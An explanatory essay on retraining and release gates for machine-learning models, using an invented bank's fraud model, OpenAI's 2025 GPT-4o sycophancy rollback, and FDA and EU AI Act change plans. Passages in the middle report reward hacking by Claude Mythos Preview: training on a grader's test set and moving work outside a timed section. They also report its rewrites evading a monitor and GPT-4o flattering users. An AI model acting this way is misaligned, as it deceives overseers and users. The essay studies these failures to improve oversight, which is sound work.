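In *Data Leakage and Deceptive Performance*, Hayat and Magnier (2025) deliberately caused data leakage by running the pipeline steps in the wrong order on a well-known set of 284,807 European card payments, 492 of them fraudulent. A tiny neural network reached 99.9% recall and 99.2% precision. The researchers did not also run the steps in the right order, so their experiment does not measure how much leakage inflated these results.

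Their precision figure is also misleading because adding the artificial frauds made half of their test set fraudulent. Their figures imply that the network wrongly flagged about 0.8% of genuine payments. At the invented bank, with 995,000 genuine payments a month, that would mean about 8,000 wrongly blocked payments and a precision of about 38%, even if the recall held up. *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2025), a study of the same payments, describes a safer approach of splitting the data first and keeping one test set at the real mix, with 123 frauds among 71,202 payments.

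Adding artificial frauds may not be worth the trouble. In *Impact of Sampling Techniques and Data Leakage on XGBoost Performance*, Kabane (2024) also split these payments before adding artificial frauds. A model trained without them had 96.5% precision and 91.5% recall. Adding them to the training set alone raised recall to 92.5% and lowered precision to 93.0%. The gain in recall amounts to fewer than five of the dataset's 492 frauds.

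Hayat and Magnier also reviewed 20 published methods for detecting card fraud. Many researchers had balanced or rescaled the data before splitting it, or had not made the order clear. Most had ignored payment dates. Thieves tend to use a method on many cards within a few weeks, so a random split puts some thefts from the same wave in the training data and others in the test data. The bank avoids this by training on earlier months and testing on later ones. The review covers academic papers. Banks may be more careful, but they rarely publish their methods.

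An AI system that builds models can also cause leakage. According to *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on evaluations of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the model found the grader's test set while building a forecasting tool and trained the tool on it. The bank's rule that builders cannot open the June payments should therefore apply to programs as well as people.

### A weight in the objective

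A team can change a model's behaviour a great deal by editing one number. To catch more fraud, many teams multiply the fraud term in log loss by a weight *w*:

L = −(1/n) × Σ [ w × y × ln(p) + (1 − y) × ln(1 − p) ]

If a certain kind of payment is fraudulent with probability *q*, the score that minimises L for it is wq / (wq + 1 − q). With a weight of 1, the score equals *q*. With a weight of 10, a payment with a 20% chance of being fraudulent gets a score of about 0.71.

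Suppose the bank blocks every payment that scores above 0.2. With a weight of 1, it blocks payments with more than a 20% chance of being fraudulent. With a weight of 10 and the same threshold, it blocks payments with more than about a 2.4% chance. The bank would refuse many more honest customers' cards, and a reviewer comparing the two versions would see only that a 1 had changed to a 10. Changes to the weight therefore need approval as strict as code changes do, including a test of the resulting model.

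The best threshold also depends on the measure a team uses to pick it. Roy assumed that a departing customer costs a telephone company 24 months of revenue and that an offer to keep the customer costs $50. The cheapest threshold was then between 0.04 and 0.07, a fifth to a tenth of the threshold with the best F1 score, and it saved about $78,000 per 1,000 customers. He also assumed that every offer works, so the real saving would be smaller.

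If approval is required to release a model but not to run an experiment, developers can try hundreds of settings without asking for approval each time. They still need to keep track of any experimental model whose output later becomes training data.

### Reward signals and reward hacking

Language model developers have many more such numbers to set. After training a model on large amounts of text, they commonly use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score, called the reward, can combine several signals, such as whether the answer is correct and whether its tone is right. OpenAI mentioned reward signals "from a variety of sources" in its account of the GPT-4o update it withdrew in 2025 (quoted in Willison, 2025).

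Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing what the developers wanted. *Reward Hacking* describes how Claude Mythos Preview, when it had to speed up some training code, moved the work into a function that ran outside the timed part. The measured time fell, but the code was no more efficient. An agent can also learn the wrong thing from a reward without cheating. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites the example of a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so the agent learned to run to the right. An agent that had learned to seek the coin would have received the same rewards during training, so a developer would have to move the coin to find out which behavior the agent had learned.

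OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless case in detail. After the release of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's answers. The cause was a reward signal for "Nerdy", a playful personality that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, this signal gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins than to other answers to the same problem. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, so its responses averaged nearly 80 times as many mentions as other responses.

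OpenAI found that the habit had spread beyond the Nerdy personality, with mentions of goblins rising by almost the same proportion in training samples without the Nerdy instructions. Developers often reuse a model's answers as training examples, which can strengthen such a habit, and OpenAI found many mentions of goblins in the examples used to train GPT-5.5. It removed the reward signal and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so the company had to add an instruction to its coding tool to suppress the mentions.

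Nothing flagged the problem during training, and the company learned of it from users and employees. A more damaging habit could spread the same way and be harder to notice. A developer could trace such a habit faster if its training records listed every reward signal with its weight and every model whose answers went into the training data.

### Graders that saw too much

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering. Developers read it for signs that a model is planning something harmful or cheating on a task. If the program that assigns rewards can also read it, training may favour reasoning that looks good, which would make the text less useful as a warning.

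Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) acknowledges that a technical error let reward code read the model's reasoning in about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. All of these episodes involved operating a computer through its screen, office tasks or a small set of science and engineering problems. The same error affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic does not know how much the error changed the models' reasoning. The company judged that this and other errors in its processes posed no significant safety risk at Mythos Preview's level of capability, but conceded that the same rigour would not be enough for more capable models.

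Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, is more critical in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. It points to an earlier error that exposed Opus 4.6's reasoning in far fewer episodes, and argues that Anthropic should have reworked its development process after noticing that error. The criticism seems fair, since checking which files each grader could read might have found both errors. A training record should therefore list what every grader can access, and a second person should check the list against the code.

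Anthropic checks its training tasks for ways to cheat before using them. It found and fixed numerous problems this way, but it has not measured how many the checks miss, and some faulty tasks got through. It also monitors episodes during training. To test the monitoring, staff ran a key part of it on a set of realistic reward hacks, and it caught about 90% of them often enough to raise a serious alarm. One of the hacks it missed was a wrong answer stated so confidently that the grader accepted it. Staff then had Mythos Preview rewrite hacks that the monitor reliably caught, to evade it. All of them still triggered the alarm after one attempt each, but about 40% no longer did after up to ten rounds with access to the monitor's reasoning. Anthropic considers that test unrealistically hard because it does not train its models against the monitor.

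The company treats its monitoring and audits as a test set, much as the bank treats its June payments. When monitoring reveals a problem, staff build a separate small test that reproduces it. They check the fix against that test and train the model on data different from both the test and the monitor's findings. If they trained on the monitor's findings, the model might learn to satisfy the monitor while keeping the bad behaviour. If a problem cannot wait for a careful fix, a developer can stop the run. Lehane (2026) writes in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that OpenAI has promised to slow or stop development in such cases.

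### Repeating a training run

An auditor may ask the bank to train the October model again and show that the result is the same. The bank would need the same snapshot, labels, code, settings, seed, software versions and, ideally, the same type of processor. Kabane published more of these details than many researchers do, listing nine settings that include the seed, the learning rate and the objective. But he named his software libraries without giving their versions, and an update to one could change the result.

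Even with all of these fixed, the two models may differ slightly. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the last digits of the result. In a common number format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Graphics processors add many numbers at once in an order that can vary between runs. Training makes many small adjustments, each depending on the one before, so tiny differences can grow. Engineers can often force a fixed order, but this makes training slower.

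If the bank has deleted a customer's payments at her request since October, it can no longer recreate the October snapshot. So it should also keep the fitted model for as long as the law allows, along with the model's scores on a fixed set of test payments. An auditor can then check how the October model behaved without retraining it.

### Is the improvement real?

Changing the seed barely affected the usual test scores of D'Amour and colleagues' 50 image classifiers, but it can affect other measures far more. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) measured certified robustness, the share of images for which a proof guarantees that small alterations will not change the model's answer. Across only ten seeds, the standard deviation was 28.8%, and the gap between the best and worst model was 83%.

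Variation between random seeds can reverse a ranking. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) compares ways to make a published model harder to retrain for harmful purposes. In one set-up, with the first seed, RepNoise had a harmfulness score of 15.74 and BECON had 27.47, where lower is better. With two further seeds, RepNoise scored 44.35 and 36.91, while BECON stayed below 25. The averages were 32.33 for RepNoise and 25.55 for BECON, so anyone who tested only the first seed would have picked the method with the worse average. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) compares variants of a tool for examining the inside of neural networks. Of 34 measures, only nine had the same winner with all three seeds, and nine had a different winner each time.

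Scores also vary by chance with the choice of test cases. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a test of 1,000 questions had a sampling error of about ±3.4 points, and the variation from retraining with new seeds was roughly twice as large. Scores can vary less when the same model is tested again without retraining. In *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), scores from three runs of one fixed model had a standard deviation below 0.5 points, much less than the uncertainty from the choice of questions.

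A simplified formula for the variance of an average score separates the two:

variance ≈ (seed variance ÷ number of seeds) + (test-case variance ÷ number of test cases)

A larger test set therefore doesn't reduce the effect of luck in training, and adding seeds doesn't correct for an unrepresentative test set. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), a study of agents in small simulated worlds, used a fuller version of this model and trained both of its designs on the same 30 seeds.

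The bank used five seeds to decide on the 42nd column in the October record, the number of minutes since the card's previous payment. It trained each version on the same data and counted the frauds among the 10,000 payments from May with the highest scores:

| Seed | 41 columns | 42 columns | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,960 | 4,060 | +100 |
| 2 | 4,040 | 4,030 | −10 |
| 3 | 4,000 | 4,010 | +10 |
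| 4 | 3,970 | 4,020 | +50 |
| 5 | 4,030 | 3,980 | −50 |
| Average | 4,000 | 4,020 | +20 |

With seed 1 alone, the builders would have reported 100 more frauds caught a month. The average gain is 20, with a standard error (the typical error in an average of this many runs) of about 26, so the gain could easily be due to chance. The bank dropped the column, though it could have trained with more seeds if it had good reason to think the column was useful.

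The candidate is the 41-column model from seed 1 because the bank had chosen that seed before it saw any results. That model was the weakest of the five on the May payments, but the bank probably loses little performance by using it. In a 2023 study by Jordan, cited in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, seeds that did better on one set of test data did no better on average on another. The correlation between test sets was much higher for certified robustness, so the bank would have to check its own models before assuming that a seed's better results are only luck.

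Training a small fraud model five times is cheap, but training a large model repeatedly may cost too much. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* used three seeds for its shorter runs and only one for runs five times as long. A developer with a single run can still measure the uncertainty from its test cases, but has to estimate the variation between seeds from smaller models.

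## Deciding whether a retrained model may replace the old one

The bank must now decide whether its October 2026 candidate may replace the current model. A release gate is the set of tests and approvals that a candidate must pass first. The bank should set the pass marks before anyone sees the results, because people who have worked on a model for weeks tend to find reasons to excuse a narrow failure.

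The gate starts with stored data, where mistakes cost nothing, and moves towards real customers:

| Stage | What the bank does | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Scores a held-back month of payments | A clear fall in recall or precision | Kinds of theft absent from that month |
| Subgroup tests | Repeats the tests by country, type of shop and customer group | A fall in one group that the average hides | Modest falls in small groups |
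| Comparison | Counts the payments on which the candidate and the current model disagree | Frauds that only the current model stops | Faults that both models share |
| Expert trial | Asks investigators to read a sample of payments and scores | Odd patterns for which nobody wrote a test | Rare faults |
| Silent running | Lets the candidate score live payments while the current model decides | Live data that differ from the training data | How customers and thieves react |
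| Small release | Lets the candidate decide for 5% of customers | Complaints and sudden jumps in refusals | Harm that is rare or builds up slowly |
| Full release | Lets the candidate decide for everyone | Faults that appear only at scale | Harm that nobody reports |
| Rollback | Switches back to the old model if something goes wrong | Nothing, but it shortens the damage | Refusals and thefts that have already happened |

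The bank has to prepare the rollback before the small release begins, even though it comes last in the table.

### How many frauds a test needs

Suppose retraining lowers recall from 80% to 77%, so that the bank misses another 150 frauds a month. A small test could easily overlook this. If each model is tested on its own sample of frauds, the number needed per model is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

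Here *p₁* and *p₂* are the two recalls. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the models are equally good, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size. The result is 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.1771) ÷ 0.0009, or about 2,900 labelled frauds per model.

The held-back month contains 5,000 frauds, which is enough. But detecting a fall as small as one point, from 80% to 79%, would take more than 25,000 frauds, which is more than five months' worth.

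Changes within subgroups are harder to detect. A country with 5% of the fraud has 250 cases a month, and a test on 250 cases will usually detect only a fall of about 11 points or more in the share caught. The bank can pool several months, but then it relies on older cases. Twenty separate subgroup tests at the 5% level also have a 64% chance of producing at least one false alarm when nothing has changed. Increases in wrong refusals are easier to detect because genuine payments are so common. In a group with 5% of those payments, the bank would usually detect a rise in wrong refusals from 0.60% to about 0.75% within a month.

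### Which frauds to count

Customers report the 1,000 thefts a month that go through, and the bank confirms the other 4,000 by asking cardholders about blocked payments.

Customer reports are tempting as test data because they record real losses. But the current model let every one of those payments through, so its recall on them is zero by construction, and almost any candidate will look better. Suppose both models block 10,000 payments:

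| Source of the label | Frauds | Caught by current model | Caught by candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer reports | 1,000 | 0 | 250 |
| Blocked payments | 4,000 | 4,000 | 3,600 |
| Both | 5,000 | 4,000 (80%) | 3,850 (77%) |

Testing only on the frauds that customers reported favours the candidate, which catches 25% of them while the current model catches none. Across all the frauds, the candidate's catch rate is three percentage points lower. Testing only on blocked payments would favour the current model, since it caught all of those frauds. The combined figures are also incomplete, because some cardholders never answer when the bank asks about a payment. Letting through a small random share of the payments that the model would have blocked helps fill these gaps.

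In this test both models score the same payments, so the bank can ignore the frauds on which they agree. The candidate misses 400 frauds that the current model catches, and catches 250 that the current model misses. Two equally good models would split those 650 roughly evenly, and chance would almost never produce a split this uneven. With this much disagreement, a paired test needs only about 1,100 frauds to detect a three-point fall. The 2,900 figure applies when the models decide on different customers' payments, as in a small release.

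### Cases that used to work

A candidate can have better average results and still fail on many cases the old model got right. If the candidate above had caught 500 frauds that the old model missed, while missing the same 400 that the old model caught, its recall would have risen to 82%, and a gate that checked only the average would have passed it.

A negative flip is a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) counts negative flips as a share of all cases, which in the bank's example is 400 out of 5,000 frauds, or 8%. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) also compares them with the new model's total errors. The improved candidate misses 900 frauds, and the old model caught 44% of them.

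Flips happen because training lowers the average loss, and log loss does not reward a model for keeping its predecessor's correct answers. When training fits one kind of payment better, it changes parameters that also affect the scores of other kinds. A new random seed alone can change some answers.

Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, measured this in language models that grade how well a passage answers a search query. They kept the instructions the same, changed only the model version, and compared the grades with human ones. With the simpler of two sets of instructions, they found:

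| Update | Grades that went from right to wrong |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash | 2.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 3.5 Flash Lite | 5.7% |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | 6.7% |
| GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini | 28.0% |

Agreement with the human graders rose in the Flash Lite and Llama updates but fell sharply in the GPT update, from 55.8% to 35.6% on one of the two test sets. The paper describes some of these percentages as shares of the grades that the older model got right, but they match the accuracy figures only if they are shares of all grades. The Gemini Flash models' overall agreement barely changed across repeated runs, so random variation in the commercial service probably explains little of the change between versions.

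The effect of an update also depended on the instructions. When the models had to answer a fixed list of questions about each passage, updating from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash broke 11.5% of grades, compared with 4.8% under the simpler instructions. The same list reduced the share of grades broken by the GPT update to 11.5%. A company that has tested a new model with one set of instructions therefore knows rather little about how it will behave with another.

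Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied five updates that raised average accuracy by 4 to 20 points. On a set of 164 programming problems, the older models had solved between 43 and 125, and each new version failed on 10 to 17 of the problems its predecessor had solved. Sheng and Lu also tried sending the 10% of requests that looked riskiest back to the old model. This brought a clear net gain in only one of the three examples they discuss, because the old model also failed on requests that the new one handled correctly.

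Small improvements may introduce the most new errors on cases the old model got right. *MUSCLE* (2024) reports more of these "negative flips" when the gain in performance is small, with rates above 60% for some updates and tasks. Monthly retraining usually brings small gains, but a fraud model is very different from the language models in that study. *Targeting Negative Flips in Active Learning using Validation Sets* (2024) is closer to the bank's case because it measures negative flips in models retrained on more data.

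The bank could keep a list of cases that the new model must still handle correctly, such as past frauds with large losses and regular payments by long-standing customers, and limit how many a candidate may get wrong. The limit can't sensibly be zero, since any real improvement changes some answers. Training can also reduce flips. The method in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) did so in image classification while maintaining or improving overall accuracy. Firms that rent a model have less control, and *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends that they use a fixed version where the supplier offers one and rerun their tests after every update, however minor.

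### Twelve small losses

Suppose the gate passes any candidate whose recall is no more than one point below the current model's, because a month of data is too little to reliably detect a one-point fall. Each approved candidate becomes the standard for the next, so recall can fall by a point at every update. It can go from 80% to 68% in twelve updates without any candidate failing the gate. The bank would then be missing 600 more frauds a month than a year earlier.

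Drug regulators call this problem bio-creep. A series of drugs, each tested as "not much worse" than the last, can end up much worse than the first. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated it for medical software. They judged each version on its sensitivity (recall) and its specificity (the share of healthy people it correctly clears). In one simulation, every proposed update lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, alternating which one fell. The first model's sensitivity was 78.8%. When the gate compared each update only with the last approved version, sensitivity fell to 71.5% on average, and specificity fell by a similar amount. When the gate compared every update with the first model, sensitivity ended at 77.9%.

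A fixed reference can let weak updates through if the first model is poor. In another simulation, the first model had a sensitivity of only 69.7%, and the proposed updates improved for a while before alternately getting worse and better. Almost any update beat the first model, so the gate that used it as the reference approved 43 versions on average and ended at a sensitivity of 74.9%. The gate that compared updates only with the last approved version ended at 80.1%. Feng and colleagues' stricter rule, which required an update to be acceptable against every version approved so far, did well in both simulations, ending at 77.8% and 79.9%.

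The strict rule was slower to approve real improvements. When every proposed update was much better than the current model, average sensitivity over the whole run was 75.3% under the strict rule and 77.1% under the comparison with the last version. The strict rule also failed badly when the ranking of the models kept changing. In one such case it ended at 63.3%, while keeping the first model would have given 77.3%. A bank cannot rule out that situation, because thieves change their methods. Feng and colleagues suggest that human experts could do a full review every couple of years, with automatic rules in between.

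The bank could keep the October 2026 model as a fixed reference and reject any candidate more than two points below it. In the example, this would stop the third update, at 77%. The bank has to test both models on the same recent payments, because last year's 80% may no longer be achievable as thieves change their methods. The reference will gradually get worse as fraud changes, so the candidate should also have to match the best version approved since then. Changing the reference should need its own approval, or the slow decline can start again.

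### Experts and live payments

In the expert trial, fraud investigators might read 300 payments on which the two models disagree. They could notice that the candidate now refuses every purchase at one chain of pharmacies, which no one had thought to test. They are unlikely to see a fault that affects one payment in 10,000. Their doubts are also hard to turn into a pass mark, so the bank should decide beforehand how to respond to them. For example, it could hold the release until someone has investigated the concern and written down the answer.

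Silent running would reveal the problem of late transactions from foreign shops, because the candidate would use the live counts. It would also show whether the candidate scores payments quickly enough. But the silent candidate refuses no payments, so the bank cannot see how people would respond to its decisions. A thief whose payment is refused may try a smaller amount, for example, and an honest customer may call the bank. The bank also learns little about recall from two weeks of silent running, because fraud labels arrive late.

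A small release reveals those reactions. The bank should choose the 5% at random, and by customer, so that nobody has a card that works under one model and fails under the other. At 5%, the candidate would face only about 250 frauds a month, so a three-point fall in recall would take more than six months to detect, plus the wait for labels. The small release therefore mainly checks for large faults and complaints, and the bank has to rely on the offline comparison for small changes in recall.

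To be able to roll back, the bank keeps the old model installed, continues to supply the data columns it uses, and rehearses the switch. It also decides what will trigger a rollback, such as twice the usual number of refusals in an hour. A rollback can also do more damage than the update. Yu and colleagues found that returning from Llama 3.1 to Llama 3 would break 21.8% of grades, while the update had broken 6.7%.

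### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how a harmful update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, got through the company's release gate. Staff test many small adjustments to training separately, then combine them into one candidate. The April 2025 candidate included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers.

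Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding back sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with users. The updated model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. This gives the bank a reason to run the whole gate on the finished candidate, even if it has already tested a new column and a new fraud weight separately.

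OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, and so did its A/B test, which compared the ratings, preferences and usage of a small number of users trying the candidate model with those of other users. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they did not identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had research under way on related issues, but none of the tests used to decide on the launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI chose to launch the model based on the favourable results despite the testers' doubts, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

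The A/B test was badly suited to catching this fault because it relied partly on user ratings, which had also helped to train the candidate. A model that had learned to flatter people would do well in both training and the test. Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, thought the biggest mistake was trusting the tests and user data over the experts.

For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four said that users in the A/B test were more likely to come back daily to this candidate, known internally as HH. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found that HH praised users and prolonged conversations too readily. Three employees said the team set up a discussion channel about sycophancy before the release.

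OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation, to limit the harm quickly. On Monday they started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid new faults.

The rollback did not fully solve the problem. OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it was GG, a late-March version that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had implicitly criticised when he complained that the last couple of updates were too sycophantic. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. A bank that keeps only one previous model could face the same choice.

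### Whether the changes held

OpenAI first blamed too much reliance on short-term feedback, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). Its longer account, three days later, promised six changes:

- It would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good.
- It would sometimes add an early testing phase for volunteers.
- It would give expert testing more weight.
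- It would improve its offline tests and A/B tests.
- It would check better whether models follow its published principles for their behaviour.
- It would announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations.

OpenAI did add a test for sycophancy. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published that August, gives the main GPT-5 model a score of 0.052, against 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o, where lower is better. In early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal in training, so part of the improvement in the offline test may come from the model learning to satisfy the score. The A/B results are stronger evidence because they come from real conversations, although OpenAI produced those figures too.

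Some evidence suggests that early testing is promising. OpenAI collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners before releasing GPT-5.5 in April 2026, according to its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). Partners with their own uses for the model may notice different things from ordinary volunteers.

It is harder to tell from outside whether testers' doubts would now stop a launch. OpenAI released GPT-5 even though the main model did significantly worse than GPT-4o on tests involving threatening hate speech and sexual exploitation. It disclosed both results, judged the sexual exploitation failures to be of low severity, and promised improvements. OpenAI was more open about this than about the April release, but a measured decline still does not automatically block a model. The release checks also did not stop the later habit of mentioning goblins.

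The commercial pressure behind the April decision continued. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" over competition and told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users. An attached memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

OpenAI also had difficulty withdrawing GPT-4o altogether. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* recounts that the company tried to replace it with GPT-5 in August 2025 but restored it for paying subscribers after users protested. OpenAI retired it on 13 February 2026. By then, a California judge had ruled that 13 lawsuits over suicides, mental breakdowns and other harm among ChatGPT users should be consolidated. Outside researchers have since found improvements in newer models, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally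 be coming to an end*, which summarises an October 2026 Wall Street Journal report. A university study it mentions found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o, and in tests by the research group Transluce, GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to reinforce possible delusions.

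## Which updates may go ahead without a new approval

The invented bank builds its own fraud model and decides for itself when a candidate may go live. Other firms need outside approval. A company that makes diagnostic software must get a regulator's approval, and a company that sells hiring software in the EU will soon have to show that the software meets the AI Act. Such approvals normally apply to one version of a product, which causes problems when the maker keeps retraining it.

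Suppose a full review takes ten weeks and a company retrains its model every month. By the time the reviewers finish October's model, the company has trained November's and December's, and customers are still using September's. The company might retrain less often, but that leaves its customers with an outdated model. If the reviewers approve only the first version and ignore the rest, their approval soon applies to a model that nobody uses.

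A change plan describes the updates a model may undergo, how the developer will test each one, and the limits each must stay within. Reviewers approve the plan together with the first version of the model. Updates that fall within the plan can then go ahead without another review, and all others go back to the reviewers.

### The American scheme for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, has the most developed scheme. It proposed "predetermined change control plans" in 2019, and Congress later wrote them into law. The current guidance for AI devices is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), first issued in December 2024. The plans are optional, and a maker without one can apply for a new authorisation whenever it wants to make a significant change.

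FDA staff explained the three parts of a plan in a webinar for manufacturers, transcribed as *Final Guidance* (2025). The description of modifications lists each planned change, whether software or people will carry it out, and whether every copy of the device will get it or only some. For each change, the modification protocol sets out how the maker will manage its data and retrain the model, which tests the new version must pass, and how the update will reach users. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together.

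One of the FDA's examples is an imaging system that highlights possible cancers in real time and comes packaged with an imaging drug. Its plan allows the maker to retrain the model to work faster, as long as sensitivity and specificity do not fall below a set level. The maker retrains it as the protocol requires, and the new version is 20% faster and statistically equivalent in accuracy. The maker can release it without asking the FDA and only has to document the change. The maker then wants a version for a different dose of the drug. The plan does not mention doses, and the change could affect safety, so the maker has to apply again.

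A planned change can also fall outside the plan because of its results. If the faster model had missed the accuracy level, the maker could not have relied on the plan, even though the plan listed the change. The maker would have had to follow the ordinary rules, which in most such cases require a new application.

The FDA recommends that plans contain only a few changes, each specific enough to test, and that the device keep its intended use. Suitable changes include retraining on new data of the same type, accepting the same kind of signal from a new source, and adapting the device to a subgroup of the patients it already serves. After each change, the maker should also update the device's labelling to give its current performance and describe the data.

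The impact assessment compares each modified version with the unmodified device. This guards against the gradual decline that Feng and colleagues simulated.

### Automatic updates

The National Law Review explains that plans can cover both automatic updates, also known as continuous learning, and updates that need a person's action or decision. FDA staff acknowledge that automatic updates are more complex. They suggest that makers set limits ("guardrails") on how far such updates can go, and discuss them with the agency before applying.

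A hypothetical heart monitor that adapts its alarm to each patient might have a plan that lets the alarm threshold move only between 100 and 130 beats a minute. The maker cannot know where any patient's monitor will settle, but it can test the device at both ends of the range and at points in between before selling it. This works well for a single threshold, but a neural network may have thousands of parameters, and nobody can test every combination. It is more practical to limit the device's behaviour in that case, for example by returning it to the last tested version if the number of alarms rises by more than a fifth in a week.

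### How many devices have a plan

*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that only 28 of the 168 such devices authorised in 2024, or 16.7%, had a predetermined change control plan. Fifteen of the 28 were in radiology. The share may have risen since, because the FDA did not issue its final guidance on these plans until December of that year. It is less clear how often makers retrain their devices. *Regulating AI Adaptation* (2024) found no earlier systematic analysis of the question, partly because developers use varying company and product names in their applications, which makes it hard to link versions of the same device.

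These studies count plans or updates and do not measure the plans' quality. Evidence on quality comes mostly from single cases, such as Fibresolve, software that helps doctors diagnose a form of lung scarring. Its makers describe an update under an authorised plan in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*. The new version had to meet the same targets for overall sensitivity and specificity as the original. No patient's data could appear in both the training and the test set. Before release, the makers also had to confirm that the update was not meaningfully worse than the previous version for any subgroup they assessed.

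That plan is fairly demanding. The overall targets stay fixed, so average performance cannot fall far. But the subgroup check compares each update with the previous version, so performance for one group of patients could drop a little with each of several updates.

Change plans are harder to write for devices built on language models, because the tests may rely on a language model to grade the device's answers. According to *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026), the FDA's guidance on change plans requires justified reference standards and test data kept separate from training data, but sets no standard for how accurate such a grader must be. In a 2026 discussion paper, the agency asked how to evaluate a machine that supervises other machines, but did not settle what evidence an update needs when a language model helped select it. The researchers propose an independent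 clinical evaluation of any such update. They acknowledge that 19 of their 66 references are preprints and that their proposal still needs testing.

### Substantial modification in EU law

The EU AI Act takes a similar approach in much less detail. A provider (the company that develops a system and puts it on the market) must carry out a conformity assessment before selling a high-risk system. This is a documented check that the system meets the Act's requirements on data, accuracy, human oversight and other matters. Providers of hiring tools do the assessment themselves.

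A "substantial modification" turns the system into a new one in law, and a new system needs a new assessment. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank, the Centre on Regulation in Europe, explains the definition in Article 3(23). A change to a system already on the market is substantial if it meets two conditions:

- The provider did not foresee or plan it in the first conformity assessment.
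- It affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, or it alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn after release do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and assessed them in the first conformity assessment. The European Commission's *Recital 128*, which reproduces an explanatory passage of the Act, describes such learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". Online learning clearly fits that description. A model that staff retrain every few months and release by hand fits it less well, but a provider that foresaw the retraining can probably rely on the definition in Article 3(23) instead. In both cases the provider has to write its plan before the first release.

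*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act leaves open how detailed the plan must be. A provider that wrote "we will retrain the model from time to time" could claim to have foreseen almost any change. CERRE observes that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define the first assessment, and argues that later changes must stay within the limits set in the original risk assessment. In the United States, an FDA reviewer can reject a vague plan before the device goes on sale, but under the Act a provider of hiring software approves its own plan, and an authority might not read it until something goes wrong.

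When a modified product needs a new assessment, the Commission's general guide to product rules, which CERRE treats as a model, allows the manufacturer to skip tests on anything the modification did not affect.

*Article 96* of the Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification. A Commission notice, *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, lists them as planned. CERRE still called them forthcoming in June 2026, and the Commission does not appear to have published them since. CERRE would like them to list changes that do and do not count, as the existing EU guidance on medical device software does.

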